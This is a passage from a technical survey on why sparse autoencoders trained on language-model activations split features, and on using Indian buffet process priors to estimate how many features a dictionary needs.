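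To test an autoencoder, the researchers presented two features separately and then together, and checked whether the pair activated the same latents as the separate features had. Agreement was poor in narrow dictionaries and generally rose sharply when the width was near the number of features. With 5,000 features, however, agreement was already high at some widths below 5,000, so the rise doesn't reliably mark the true count. In a version with directions from a real dictionary for Google's Gemma 3, agreement could also be high at very small widths. Bolik and colleagues suggest that many inputs then share the same few latents. High agreement therefore doesn't show that any latent matches a feature.

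The experiment is also a weak test of the theorems. With 500 or 1,000 features in 1,000 dimensions there is no superposition, because the features do not outnumber the dimensions. With 5,000 features there is superposition, but about a fifth of them, or 1,000, are active at once, so the condition 2k ≤ d fails badly and the theorems no longer guarantee a unique dictionary. A better test would use thousands of features, with perhaps a few dozen active at once, and count how many latents point along a true feature as the width passes K*.

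### The right width with the wrong L0

The theorems assume that we know k, the largest number of features active at once. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows what can happen when the width is right but L0 is wrong. Its smallest example has five perpendicular features, of which two are active on average. One of the five tends to fire with each of the other four. The researchers initialized a five-latent autoencoder at the correct solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8. The latents for those four features each took on a component of the fifth. When the researchers made the correlations negative, the latents took on a negative component instead. With an L0 of 2, training recovered all five features.

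In a larger example, with 50 features and an average of 11 active, an L0 of 5 corrupted every latent. An L0 of 18 mixed some features but left many latents correct. At an L0 of 5, the trained dictionary had a squared error of 2.73 and a dictionary of the true directions had an error of 4.88, so choosing between them by reconstruction error would reject the true one.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose another way to choose L0. They project activations onto all the latents' directions, rank the projections, and examine one ranked below those of the latents that should be active. This projection should be close to zero if each latent tracks a single feature, and larger if latents mix features. In the example with 50 features, it was smallest at the true L0 of 11. They conclude that most commonly used autoencoders have too low an L0. If so, much of the observed splitting occurred in dictionaries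 that would not have learned the correct features even with the correct number of latents. Estimating K* therefore also requires estimating how many features are active at once.

Extra width also does not ensure that every feature gets a latent. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) studied how GPT-2 small handles sentences that name two people, repeat one name, and call for the other as the next word. They used labels for the names and their order to build a dictionary of about 500 features for one part of the network, and trained autoencoders with up to 8,192 latents on the same activations. The autoencoders often had a latent for each of the 216 names when it belonged to the person named once, but had latents for at most 22 of them when the name was the repeated one.

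Both roles affect the model's answer, but the directions for the repeated name are slightly shorter. When the researchers shortened the directions for the other role, the autoencoders found more of the repeated names. So a dictionary sixteen times larger than necessary can still miss most of a known group of features.

### Composites of fewer atoms

Splitting can also occur when the dictionary already has a latent for every feature. Suppose every token has one of the three colours and one of the three shapes from Leask and colleagues' example. Each colour and shape is a feature of strength 1, all six directions are perpendicular, and the nine combinations are equally common. Combining features in one latent reduces the L1 penalty, as it does in absorption. A red triangle has a penalty of 2 with separate latents for "red" and "triangle", but only √2 ≈ 1.41 with a single latent along their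 sum.

The table below gives the dictionary with the lowest loss at each width among those that use latents for single features and for pairs, reconstruct every token exactly, and have an offset of zero.

| Width | Cheapest dictionary | Average L1 penalty (units of λ) |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | three colours and three shapes | 2.00 |
| 7 | the same six, plus "red triangle" | 1.93 |
| 8 | two colours, three shapes, and the three pairs with the third colour | 1.80 |
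| 9 | all nine pairs | 1.41 |

At a width of nine, the dictionary no longer has a latent for red, although red is one of the six features that generated the data. An encoder can easily implement latents for pairs such as "red triangle". If that latent gives the red and triangle directions a weight of √2 each and has a threshold of √2, it fires with strength √2 on a red triangle and not at all on a red square.

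Here K* is six, and a dictionary that grows beyond that gets further from the true features. Combinations can far outnumber atoms. Three attributes with ten values each have 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 atoms but 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 combinations. Using one latent for a combination of three atoms reduces the L1 term from 3 to √3 ≈ 1.73, so the incentive to combine atoms is stronger than with pairs. Reducing λ weakens this incentive but doesn't reverse it.

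With a TopK encoder and k = 1, only the pairs can reconstruct the tokens exactly. With k = 2, both dictionaries have zero error, so the loss does not favor either. Leask and colleagues designed their meta-SAEs to recover atoms from latents like the pairs.

Bolik and colleagues have relevant evidence from real networks. They put up to five adjectives before a noun in a short sentence and compared the latents active on the noun. If latents stood for independent properties, changing "shovel" to "yellow shovel" should keep the "shovel" latents active and add some for "yellow". Instead, typically between 20 and 60 percent of the original latents stopped firing, and that share grew with the number of adjectives.

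This is what we would expect if a latent for the combination replaced latents for the parts. But Bolik and colleagues doubt that absorption is the main cause, because Matryoshka autoencoders, which researchers designed to reduce it, showed a similar pattern. The network itself may also process the noun differently once an adjective precedes it. In middle layers, roughly 60 percent of the lost latents had been active earlier in the computation. (For TopK autoencoders, some loss is unavoidable, since each new active latent has to displace another.)

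### A continuous feature that latents tile

Some features may not be single directions at all. Suppose the values of one feature lie on a circle of radius 1, and only one latent may be active for each point. The latent can take any strength, so a point at an angle φ from its direction has an error of sin φ. To keep the error below ε, each latent can cover an arc of at most 2 arcsin ε, and covering the whole circle takes

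π / arcsin ε

latents, rounded up. An error of 0.1 needs 32 latents, an error of 0.01 needs 315, and an error of 0.001 needs 3,142. If two latents may be active, four directions at right angles reconstruct every point exactly. In fact, three directions 120 degrees apart are enough.

But an L1 penalty favours more than three or four directions. With n evenly spaced directions, every point is an exact combination of the two directions nearest to it, and the average penalty is tan(π/n) / (π/n), which falls as n grows.

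| Number of directions | Largest error with one active latent | Average L1 penalty with two active latents and no error (units of λ) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.87 | 1.654 |
| 4 | 0.71 | 1.273 |
| 8 | 0.38 | 1.055 |
| 32 | 0.098 | 1.003 |
| 315 | 0.010 | 1.00003 |

The penalty never stops falling, but the gains soon become tiny.

In a probability model, the number of latents the data can support depends on the noise variance. If activations scatter around the circle with a standard deviation of 0.1, latents spaced much more closely than that predict almost the same distribution of activations. The data could then support a few dozen latents, or roughly ten times as many if the standard deviation were 0.01. A Bayesian method might give a stable count here, but the count would reflect the noise level rather than the number of features, since the process has only a single feature, which is two-dimensional.

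Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove a general version of the result for one active latent. Suppose a feature occupies a subspace of q dimensions, its values have length t, and they fill at least a small patch of the directions in that subspace. If at most k latents may be active and k is less than q, keeping the error below ε takes at least

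C (t/ε)^((q − k)/k)

directions, where C does not depend on ε. Once k reaches q, just q directions give zero error.

The exponent comes from a counting argument. With n directions, there are at most about nᵏ ways to choose the k active ones. Each choice can exactly reconstruct only the points in a flat k-dimensional slice, and the points within ε of that slice make up a fraction of about (ε/t)^(q − k) of the sphere. To cover the patch, nᵏ (ε/t)^(q − k) must exceed some constant, and solving for n gives the bound.

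For a feature with eight dimensions, halving the error multiplies the bound by 128 if one latent may be active, by 8 if two may be, and by 2 if four may be. With one active latent, the exponent is q − 1, so the number of directions grows exponentially with the feature's dimension. (The theorem allows negative strengths, so one direction can serve two opposite arcs. On that count, the circle needs 16 directions for an error of 0.1 and 158 for 0.01.)

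Dalili and Mahdavi also prove that an L1 penalty can favor splitting even without a limit on active latents. They start from a dictionary of q perpendicular directions, which can already represent every value of the feature, and assume the values are spread evenly over the sphere. If λ is moderate and the codes are optimal, adding any other direction in the subspace lowers the average loss. The proof does not cover TopK.

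They did test TopK on artificial data, counting the latents that made up 90 percent of each feature's reconstruction. For 16-dimensional features, the count was about 32 when L0 was 64, but 647 when L0 was 32, where reconstruction was also worse. For four-dimensional features, it stayed near 8. The stable counts, 32 and 8, are twice the number of dimensions, which makes sense because non-negative codes can use two opposite latents for each dimension.

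### How tiling competes with rare features

If a common feature can use hundreds of latents, fewer are left for the rest. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, model this as a problem of allocation. (A feature manifold is a feature with continuous values in several dimensions, such as the circle.) They assume that each latent serves only one feature and that different features occupy perpendicular subspaces. Feature i occurs with frequency pᵢ and receives nᵢ latents, which leave it with a loss of L(nᵢ). Training then amounts to minimising

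Σ pᵢ L(nᵢ), subject to Σ nᵢ = K

If every feature is a single direction, one latent each is enough, and the dictionary covers the K most common features. Now suppose instead that L(n) falls as n to the power −β, and that frequencies fall with rank as i to the power −(1 + α). At the best allocation, one more latent would be worth the same to every feature that has any. This makes nᵢ proportional to i to the power −(1 + α)/(1 + β), and there are two regimes:

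- If α is smaller than β, the number of features with at least one latent grows in proportion to K.
- If β is smaller than α, common features absorb most of the new latents. The number of features found grows only as K to the power (1 + β)/(1 + α).

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, for example, a dictionary ten times as wide finds only about five times as many features. A single continuous feature can be enough to cause this. In one simulation, only the most common feature was continuous and the others were single directions, yet a dictionary of 100 million latents found just 3 million features. Its width was more than 30 times the number of features found. The width also gives little information about K*, which includes any rarer features that the dictionary has missed.

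Michaud and colleagues do not know which regime real autoencoders are in. To estimate α, they ranked the latents of two Gemma Scope dictionaries by how often they fire and found that firing rates fall as rank raised to the exponents −0.57 and −0.74. They take this to suggest an α of about 0.5 to 0.7. But the exponent in their model is −(1 + α), so these values would make α negative, outside the range the model covers. Absorption and tiling would also distort the firing rates.

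To estimate β, Michaud and colleagues trained autoencoders on artificial shapes. On the surfaces of spheres with six to eight dimensions, the loss fell slowly, with β around 0.05, and the autoencoders could use at least 10,000 latents on the higher-dimensional spheres. When the points also varied in length, from 0.5 to 2, the loss stopped improving at about two latents per dimension. Michaud and colleagues think that features in real networks do vary in length, and consider this the best argument that tiling may not be a serious problem.

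That plateau seems to conflict with Dalili and Mahdavi's proof, since on a sphere of any radius an extra direction should lower the loss if λ is small enough. The encoder probably explains the difference. The proof uses the best code for each point separately, whereas a trained latent fires whenever its input passes a fixed threshold. A threshold that selects a narrow range of directions among points of length 1 selects a much wider range among points of length 2, which makes fine tiling difficult. Michaud and colleagues tested only ReLU and JumpReLU, a variant with a learned threshold. A TopK encoder compares latents with one another, so which latents fire depends less on length, and the plateau might not occur with that encoder.

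### Splitting that follows noise

Makelov and colleagues found a case of splitting with no obvious structure behind it. In the sentences they gave GPT-2, the person named once comes first or second, so the order is a binary attribute. Their autoencoders nevertheless split this attribute into ten or more latents, each of which fired on a small set of sentences with no clear meaning in common. The latents were more similar across random seeds and training sets than chance would predict, so overfitting cannot fully explain the splitting.

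To reproduce this, they built an example with two clusters in 100 dimensions. Each activation is one of two opposite centres, each at a distance of 2 from the origin, plus Gaussian noise of variance 1 in every dimension. The ideal dictionary has two latents, each pointing at one centre. They compared it with an untrained dictionary of 1,000 latents, with directions drawn at random from the same distribution as the data. They tuned both dictionaries for each value of λ and estimated the loss each would have with unlimited data. The random dictionary had the lower loss at every λ they tried, up to the point where the ideal latents fired on fewer than 2 percent of activations. This is a numerical result for a grid of values, not a proof, but it rules out a shortage of data as the cause.

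The random dictionary probably does better because most of an activation's squared length is noise. The average squared length is 4 + 100 = 104, and only 5 of that lies along the line through the two centres. Two latents on that line cannot reconstruct any of the other 99. Among 1,000 random directions, a few will happen to point roughly the same way as the noise in any given activation, and using them lowers the error.

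The incentive disappears in a probability model with the correct noise variance, because the noise term already accounts for errors of that size. The autoencoder's loss does not represent the noise variance separately, since λ combines the noise level with the sparsity of the codes. Of the cases considered here, Bayesian model selection has the clearest advantage over the training loss in this one.

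### Observations that would tell the accounts apart

The three explanations predict different results when an experimenter holds the width fixed and raises L0 with a TopK encoder. They also differ on the geometry of the split latents.

| | Close features | Composites | Tiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of raising L0 at a fixed width | Split latents remain | Latents for the parts can replace them | About two latents per dimension are enough |
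| Directions of the split latents | The same in every training run | Sums of parts that recur in other latents | Spread through a small subspace, and free to differ between runs |
| Activations between neighbouring directions | Rare | Rare | Common |

Sweeping L0 is probably the most useful of these tests, because a limit on active latents encourages both composites and tiles. Dalili and Mahdavi's artificial data show the expected drop for tiling, from 647 latents to 32. In Gemma Scope, absorption is less frequent at higher L0, which is consistent with composites. Neither result shows how much of the splitting in a real dictionary would disappear. The sweep should also have an upper limit, since too high an L0 mixes features too.

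The 94 percent match between GPT-2 dictionaries of equal size from different training runs, at a similarity threshold of 0.7, is weaker evidence for definite features than it looks. Suppose two runs each tile a circle with eight evenly spaced latents, at unrelated rotations. Every latent in one run is still within 22.5 degrees of a latent in the other, so its best match has a similarity of at least 0.92 and passes the threshold. A useful comparison would need a much stricter threshold or a check of whether the mismatched latents span the same subspace.

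Michaud and colleagues tried a related test on single dictionaries. If latents densely tile a feature with few dimensions, they should have nearly identical neighbours. For instance, neighbours among 32 evenly spaced directions on a circle have a cosine similarity of 0.98. In Gemma Scope they found few such pairs. Some dictionaries had between 10 and 100 latents with a neighbour above 0.97, but in the one they examined closely, those neighbours were all dead. In the image model Inception-v1, a meaningful fraction of latents had very similar neighbours, but these could be duplicates rather than tiling.

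The Gemma result is evidence against dense tiling of circles and other simple curves. It is weaker evidence against dense tiling of higher-dimensional features, where there is more room between neighbours. For example, a thousand random directions in eight dimensions typically have nearest neighbours with a similarity of only about 0.9.

Interventions can test whether the values between latents matter to the network. In the language model Mistral-7B, Dalili and Mahdavi found that activations for the names of months form a ring in calendar order, and that moving an activation around the ring changes the model's predictions. They also identified 77 latents in an existing dictionary that respond to these names. Because there are only twelve months, twelve separate features with directions arranged in calendar order could produce the same two-dimensional ring. One could distinguish the two explanations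 by moving an activation part of the way from March to April and checking whether the model treats it as a date late in March or switches from one month to the other.

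## The Indian buffet process: a prior with no fixed number of features

Each explanation of splitting implies a different number of features, so a prior that fixes the number in advance assumes that one of them is correct. An experimenter could fit a model at each width and compare their marginal likelihoods. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Nonparametric Models* (Gershman and Blei, 2011) instead describes fitting a single model with no upper limit on its number of components. The data then determine how many components the model uses, and the number can grow as more data arrive.

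The Indian buffet process (IBP), which Griffiths and Ghahramani (2005) introduced in *Infinite Latent Feature Models and the Indian Buffet Process*, is a standard prior with no fixed number of features for data in which one object can have several features at once. It is a distribution over a binary matrix Z with a row for each object and a column for each feature, where a 1 means the object has the feature. For a sparse autoencoder, the rows are tokens, the columns are latents, and a 1 means the latent is active on that token. The IBP is a prior only on which latents are active, so their directions and strengths need separate priors.

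### Letting the number of latents go to infinity

The derivation starts with K latents. Latent k has a frequency πₖ, the probability that it fires on any given token:

πₖ ~ Beta(α/K, 1)

zᵢₖ ~ Bernoulli(πₖ)

The first line gives each frequency a beta distribution, with density proportional to π to the power α/K − 1 between 0 and 1. In the second line, the latent fires or not independently on each token i, given its frequency. When K is large, nearly all the frequencies are close to zero. The mean frequency is α/(K + α), so the expected number of active latents on a token is Kα/(K + α). This number approaches α as K grows but never exceeds it, so the rows stay sparse as columns are added.

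Averaging over πₖ gives the probability of a whole column. If the latent fires on a particular set of m tokens out of N, that probability is

(α/K) Γ(m + α/K) Γ(N − m + 1) / Γ(N + 1 + α/K)

where Γ is the gamma function, which equals (n − 1)! at a whole number n. The columns are independent, so the probability of the matrix is the product of K such terms.

As K goes to infinity, the probability of any particular matrix goes to zero, because the same latents could sit in ever more column positions. Column order has no meaning in a dictionary, so Griffiths and Ghahramani group all matrices that differ only in column order into a class, [Z], and compute the probability of the whole class.

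This probability has a finite limit. As before, K+ counts the latents used at least once. Write H(N) for the harmonic number 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N. For large K, a column with m ones has a probability of about (α/K) c(m), where

c(m) = (m − 1)! (N − m)! / N!

An empty column has a probability of about 1 − α H(N)/K, and there are nearly K of them, so together they contribute exp(−α H(N)). The used columns can occupy the K positions in about K to the power K+ ways, which cancels the factors of 1/K. What remains is

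P([Z]) = exp(−α H(N)) · ∏ₖ α c(mₖ) / ∏ₕ Kₕ!

The first product runs over the K+ used columns. The second corrects for identical columns, where Kₕ is the number of columns with the pattern h of ones and zeros. Reordering the tokens does not change the probability, a property called exchangeability.

### The buffet, and a small matrix drawn by hand

The name comes from a way of generating the matrix one row at a time. Customers, who represent tokens, enter a restaurant with an endless buffet of dishes, which represent latents. The first customer takes a Poisson(α) number of dishes. (A Poisson distribution describes how many of a large number of independent, rare events occur, and its variance equals its mean.) Customer i takes each previously tried dish with probability m/i, where m is the number of earlier customers who took it, and then tries a Poisson(α/i) number of new dishes.

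The table shows one draw for four tokens with α = 2. Its last four columns are the matrix.

| Token | Probability of each existing latent | Mean number of new latents | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | A 1/2, B 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | A 2/3, B 1/3, C 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | A 3/4, B 1/4, C 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Latent A became popular early and kept being chosen, while B fired only once. The latents fire on 4, 1, 2 and 1 tokens, so the factors α c(m) are 1/2, 1/2, 1/6 and 1/2, and their product is 1/48. H(4) is 25/12, so the probability of this class is exp(−25/6)/48, or about 1 in 3,100. Multiplying the probabilities of the individual choices in the table gives half this probability, because the first token's two latents could equally have appeared in the other order.

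The number of new latents has a mean of α for the first token, α/2 for the second, α/3 for the third, and so on. A sum of independent Poisson counts is Poisson, so K+ has a Poisson distribution with mean α H(N). Here that mean is 4.2, and the draw produced four latents. The number of active latents is Poisson(α) for the first token and, by exchangeability, for every other token, so α is the expected L0.

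### How quickly the frequencies fall

The buffet leaves the frequencies out of sight. Teh, Görür and Ghahramani, in *Stick-breaking Construction for the Indian Buffet Process*, recover them and list them from largest to smallest. In the finite model, the probability that one frequency is below x is x to the power α/K. The probability that all K of them are below x is this raised to the power K, which is x to the power α. The largest frequency therefore has a Beta(α, 1) distribution. The same argument applies to the rest, and in the limit the k-th largest frequency is

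μₖ = ν₁ ν₂ … νₖ, with each ν drawn independently from Beta(α, 1)

One can picture a stick of length 1 that someone repeatedly shortens to a random fraction of its length, recording the length each time.

The mean of each ν is α/(α + 1), so the expected frequency of the k-th latent is (α/(α + 1))^k, which declines exponentially with k. With α = 50, it halves every 35 latents. Each tenfold range of small frequencies also contains the same number of latents on average. For α = 50, that number is 50 ln 10, or about 115, whether the range is one token in a hundred to one in a thousand or one in a million to one in ten million.

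### Joining the prior to activations

Griffiths and Ghahramani connect the matrix to data with a linear-Gaussian model. It is the generative model behind the autoencoder's loss, x = b + D z + ε, except that the code z is binary and each coordinate of the dictionary D has a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and standard deviation τ. (The name D and the offset b follow the autoencoder's notation.) This choice makes it possible to average over all dictionaries exactly. Let X hold the activations minus the offset, one token per row, let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, and define S = ZᵀZ + (σ²/τ²) I, where I is the identity matrix. Then

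ln p(X | Z) = −tr(Xᵀ(I − Z S⁻¹ Zᵀ)X) / 2σ² − (d/2) ln|S| − dK ln(τ/σ) + constant

Here tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries and |S| is the determinant of S. The first term measures how well the best directions fit the activations, given which latents fire. The next two terms penalise size. For a single latent that fires on 100 tokens, with σ = τ = 1, S is the number 101 and the penalty is (d/2) ln 101, as in the small example with BIC. For a latent that never fires, the two terms cancel, so adding an unlimited number of silent latents leaves the likelihood unchanged, as the infinite limit requires.

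In *Bayesian nonparametric latent feature models*, Ghahramani, Griffiths and Sollich (2006) tested the model on 100 artificial images of 36 pixels, each a noisy sum of up to four shapes. They started with a single feature and sampled from the posterior. The four most common features in their final sample matched the four shapes.

Photographs gave a less tidy result. In a shorter conference version of their paper, Griffiths and Ghahramani took 100 pictures of up to four objects: a $20 bill, a Klein bottle, a handaxe and a mobile phone. The sampler settled on about seven features. The four most common tracked the objects perfectly, although three of them indicated that an object was absent. The others coded for slight differences in the objects' positions, a small case of latents covering a continuous variable. These extra features are not errors, because position affects the pixels, but they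 made K+ nearly twice the number of objects.

The prior also adds a penalty on codes that BIC lacks. One more latent that fires on m particular tokens multiplies the prior probability by α c(m), assuming that no other latent has the same pattern. This equals α divided by m times the number of ways to choose m tokens out of N. Take the latent from the earlier calculation, which fires on 80,000 of 8 billion tokens. The penalty comes to about a million nats, or 12.5 nats per firing. To justify itself, the latent has to reduce the squared error by about 25σ² each time it fires, compared with 0.15σ² under BIC. (This counts a single set of firing tokens. Averaging over other plausible sets would lower the bar somewhat.)

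### How many latents the prior implies for a language model

The dictionaries that Leask and colleagues trained on GPT-2 had between 35 and 44 active latents per token, so α = 50 is a reasonable value. For the 8 billion tokens of Bricken and colleagues, H(N) is 23.38, and the expected number of latents used at least once is

50 × 23.38 ≈ 1,169

with a standard deviation of only 34. This is far below the dictionaries in use, which had up to 131,072 latents for this corpus and 16 million for GPT-4.

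A larger corpus would barely raise the expected number of latents, because H(N) grows like ln N. At α = 50, each tenfold increase in the corpus adds only 115 latents, so the corpus would need about 10^1138 tokens for the IBP to imply 131,072 latents. Raising α to 5,600 instead would give that number, but the average token would then have 5,600 active latents.

The cause is that α sets both the number of latents per token and the total. Ghahramani and colleagues separate the two with a second parameter, β. They draw the frequencies from Beta(αβ/K, β) before taking K to infinity. In the resulting buffet, customer i takes an existing dish with probability m/(β + i − 1) and tries a Poisson(αβ/(β + i − 1)) number of new ones. The expected L0 is still α, but K+ now has the mean

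α × [β/β + β/(β + 1) + … + β/(β + N − 1)]

When β = 1, this is the ordinary IBP. As β approaches zero, all tokens share the first token's latents, and as β goes to infinity, no two tokens share any. With α = 50 and 8 billion tokens, setting β = 1,000 gives an expected K+ of about 795,000.

Suppose two researchers have the same corpus and expect the same L0, but one sets β to 1 and the other to 1,000. Before either looks at an activation, their priors differ by a factor of 680 in the expected number of latents. These priors depend on the corpus only through its length. Anyone who reports that the IBP "infers" the size of a dictionary should therefore state how they chose β, or what prior they gave it.

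Fitting the model can shrink this difference. For a latent that fires on one token in 100,000, changing β from 1 to 1,000 raises the prior odds by a factor of about 1,000, or 6.9 nats, which is tiny next to the million nats that depend on its codes. The choice of β can decide the result for latents that fire only a few times, because there is less data on them. The two researchers may therefore get similar posterior counts of common latents but different total counts, which include the rare ones. Either posterior could still be wrong about the true count.

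### Logarithmic, power-law and bounded growth

With either of these priors, K+ eventually grows in proportion to ln N. Teh and Görür, in *Indian Buffet Processes with Power-law Behavior*, add a third parameter, σ, between 0 and 1. This σ is unrelated to the noise σ above, and their c plays the role of β. After n customers, the next one takes an existing dish with probability (m − σ)/(n + c). Subtracting σ reduces this probability by a larger proportion for rare dishes. The mean number of new dishes per customer now falls only as n to the power σ − 1, so K+ grows as N to the power σ. When σ = 0, the process reduces to the two-parameter IBP.

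By contrast, *The convergent Indian buffet process* (Ohn, 2022) argues that the other processes generate many unnecessary features when the true number is finite, and gives the example of stock returns driven by a few important sources. Its prior first draws the total number of features from a Poisson distribution with mean γ. It then draws each feature's frequency from Beta(a, κ + 1), where a and κ are two further settings. As N grows, the expected K+ rises and levels off at γ.

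The table gives the expected K+ under all four priors, each with an expected L0 of 50. The power-law row uses c = 1 and σ = 0.5. The bounded row uses γ = 100,000, a = 1 and κ = 1,998, which makes the average frequency 1 in 2,000.

| Prior | 8 million tokens | 8 billion tokens | 8 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 824 | 1,169 | 1,514 |
| Two-parameter, β = 1,000 | 449,000 | 795,000 | 1.14 million |
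| Three-parameter (power law) | 319,000 | 10.1 million | 319 million |
| Convergent (bounded) | 99,975 | 100,000 | 100,000 |

Under the power law, a thousand times more text gives about 32 times as many latents. At 8 billion tokens, this prior implies a number of latents of the same order of magnitude as in Gao and colleagues' largest dictionary, but a slightly different σ would give a very different number.

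The first three priors all give zero probability to a finite K*, the true number of features, because in the stick-breaking form each of the infinitely many latents has a frequency above zero. Under Bayes' rule, no data can raise a prior probability of zero. These models do provide a posterior for K+, the number of features in this particular corpus, and they predict that a longer corpus would contain more.

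Ghahramani and colleagues chose this deliberately because they doubt that a single finite representation correctly describes most data. A patient's symptoms, for instance, may reflect known diseases, unknown diseases, and any number of genetic and environmental factors. The same could be true of text. If the number of things a network can represent has no practical limit, K+ should keep growing, and K* has no correct value.

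The convergent process has a finite K*, but the experimenter sets its likely size by choosing γ. With γ fixed at 100,000, the prior probability that K* lies between about 99,400 and 100,600 is 95 percent. A broad prior on γ would better reflect uncertainty about K*.

Even then, the growth of K+ might not reveal a ceiling. With γ still at 100,000 and the expected L0 still at 50, setting κ = 0 and a = 0.0005 makes most features extremely rare. The expected K+ at 8 billion tokens is then 1,163, compared with 1,169 for the ordinary IBP. Although this prior has a finite number of features and the IBP has infinitely many, their counts would be too similar to tell them apart on any corpus of realistic length. Ohn proves more generally that his process approaches the two-parameter IBP as a goes to zero and γ rises to compensate.

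### The frequencies of real latents

The growth laws differ because they imply different patterns of frequency, and researchers can measure how often the latents of a trained dictionary fire. Ayonrinde (2024), in *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders*, did this for the open-source autoencoders of Gao and colleagues. He found that the frequencies approximately follow Zipf's law, in which frequency is inversely proportional to rank. His fitted curve for activations of the size of GPT-2's is

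frequency of the r-th most common latent ∝ 1/(r + 6.8)

with a fitted exponent of about 1.0 on the denominator. The Zipf curve explains 98.2 percent of the variance overall, and 99.6 percent between ranks 100 and 20,000.

Over that middle range, the curve falls by a factor of 187. The priors in the table give very different figures:

| | Fall in frequency from rank 100 to rank 20,000 |
|---|---|
| Ayonrinde's fitted curve | 187 |
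| IBP, α = 50 | more than 10¹⁷⁰ |
| Two-parameter, β = 1,000 | about 7 |
| Three-parameter, σ = 0.5 | about 11,000 |

The ordinary IBP fits very poorly here. The two-parameter process does better with β at about 110, which gives roughly the right total fall in frequency across the range, but its curve has the wrong shape. By rank 2,000 the frequency has fallen by a factor of about 4, compared with 19 under Zipf's law.

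Teh and Görür found something similar with words. They modelled which words occur in the documents of 20 online newsgroups, and the best-fitting σ was about 0.47. To account for the many rare words, the two-parameter process needed a much larger c than the power-law model, 25.9 instead of 4.1, and it still fitted the word counts much less well. The power-law model's better fit made little difference when they used the models to assign documents to newsgroups. It classified 79.9 percent correctly, compared with 78.7 percent for the two-parameter process, and with more training data both classified 85.5 percent correctly.

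So a power law looks like the best of these priors for latents. But the three-parameter process only allows exponents steeper than −1, because frequency falls with rank to the power −1/σ and σ must be below 1. Ayonrinde's estimate is right at that limit. Michaud and colleagues found exponents of −0.57 and −0.74 in two Gemma Scope dictionaries, which are too shallow for the process to produce.

The boundary exists because the frequencies of all the latents add up to L0, which is finite, whereas 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. A curve as shallow as the measured ones therefore cannot continue forever. Either it steepens at ranks beyond the dictionary's width, which is compatible with an infinite number of features, or the features run out, which gives a finite K*. A dictionary of fixed width does not show which is right.

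The rare end of the curve would be the most informative, but its measurements are the least reliable. Beyond rank 20,000, Ayonrinde's latents depart considerably from the fitted curve. He suggests that they are underused because they receive few updates during training, which makes them less useful and so rarer still. That is plausible, but a real steepening of the curve could look much the same. The frequencies also depend on the dictionary's width, because common latents split. Treating a trained dictionary's frequencies as those of the network's own features therefore requires a further assumption.

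### Do activations satisfy the assumptions?

The restriction to binary codes is easy to remove. Griffiths and Ghahramani suggest multiplying each 1 in the matrix by a separately drawn strength. James (2014), in *Poisson Latent Feature Calculus for Generalized Indian Buffet Processes*, derives the posterior for entries with any distribution that allows zero, including distributions in which a latent's strength depends on how often it fires.

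The distribution of L0 across tokens is harder to change. If α = 50, the number of active latents per token follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of about 7, so about 95 percent of tokens should have between 36 and 64. Doshi-Velez and Williamson (2015), in *Restricted Indian Buffet Processes*, explain that the Poisson distribution follows from the independence of the columns, so the two- and three-parameter versions have it too. A TopK autoencoder with k = 50 allows no variation, so its columns cannot be independent. Once we have found 50 active latents on a token, we know that all the others are inactive.

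Their restricted process allows any distribution for the number of active latents, including a fixed number as in TopK. When the number is fixed, however, only the relative odds of the latents affect which ones fire, so even unlimited data cannot determine the latents' underlying frequencies.

The IBP also ignores the order of the tokens, although neighbouring tokens are far from independent. If this dependence reduced the effective length of the corpus to a tenth, the expected K+ of the ordinary IBP with α = 50 would fall by 115. With the square-root power law, it would fall by a factor of about three.

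The IBP's most damaging assumption is that latents fire independently of one another, given their frequencies. In practice, some features imply others, as the word "short" always starts with S, and some exclude others, as a red shape is not also blue. Suppose a child feature implies a parent that fires on 25 percent of tokens. Under independence, the parent would accompany any one occurrence of the child with probability 0.25, and 100 occurrences in a row with probability of about 1 in 10⁶⁰.

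The posterior can favour different latents that don't produce such improbable codes. A latent active on a fraction p of N tokens lowers the log prior by about N times its entropy, −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p). The table applies this to two cases, each comparing two dictionaries that reconstruct the activations exactly. The first case is the parent and child from the earlier absorption example. In the second, every token has one of ten equally common colours and one of ten equally common shapes, and colour is independent of shape.

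| | Latents that match the features | Prior penalty (nats per token) | Alternative latents | Prior penalty (nats per token) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent and child | two, with frequencies 0.25 and 0.05 | 0.76 | two, with frequencies 0.20 and 0.05 (absorption) | 0.70 |
| Colours and shapes | 20, with frequency 0.1 | 6.50 | 100, with frequency 0.01 (one for each combination) | 5.60 |

The IBP favours absorption, just as the L1 penalty does. In this case K+ is right and the latents are wrong. With colours and shapes, the count is wrong too. The 100 combinations need 80 more directions than the 20 features, but that penalty grows only with the logarithm of the corpus, while the saving on codes grows in proportion to it. In a layer of 512 dimensions, the combinations win after roughly 150,000 tokens. (A latent that fires on every token could serve as a baseline, so that one colour and one shape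 would need no latent. That lowers 6.50 to 5.85, which is still more than 5.60.)

A prior that included these dependencies would remove the incentive. If the child could fire only with its parent, the penalty for the correct latents would be 0.69, slightly below that for absorption. If the prior made the ten colours mutually exclusive, and likewise the ten shapes, the penalty for the 20 features would be 2 ln 10, or 4.61. Treating the 100 combinations as one exclusive group gives the same figure, so the penalty on directions would make the total lower for the 20 features.

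Such a prior has to specify, or learn, which latents are children of others and which latents exclude one another. For a language model, nobody knows these relationships in advance, and learning them means searching over arrangements of latents as well as the number of latents. Doshi-Velez and Williamson mention IBP variants with correlated features, but in these the number of active features per token still follows a Poisson distribution.

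## Automatic relevance determination: letting unneeded latents switch off

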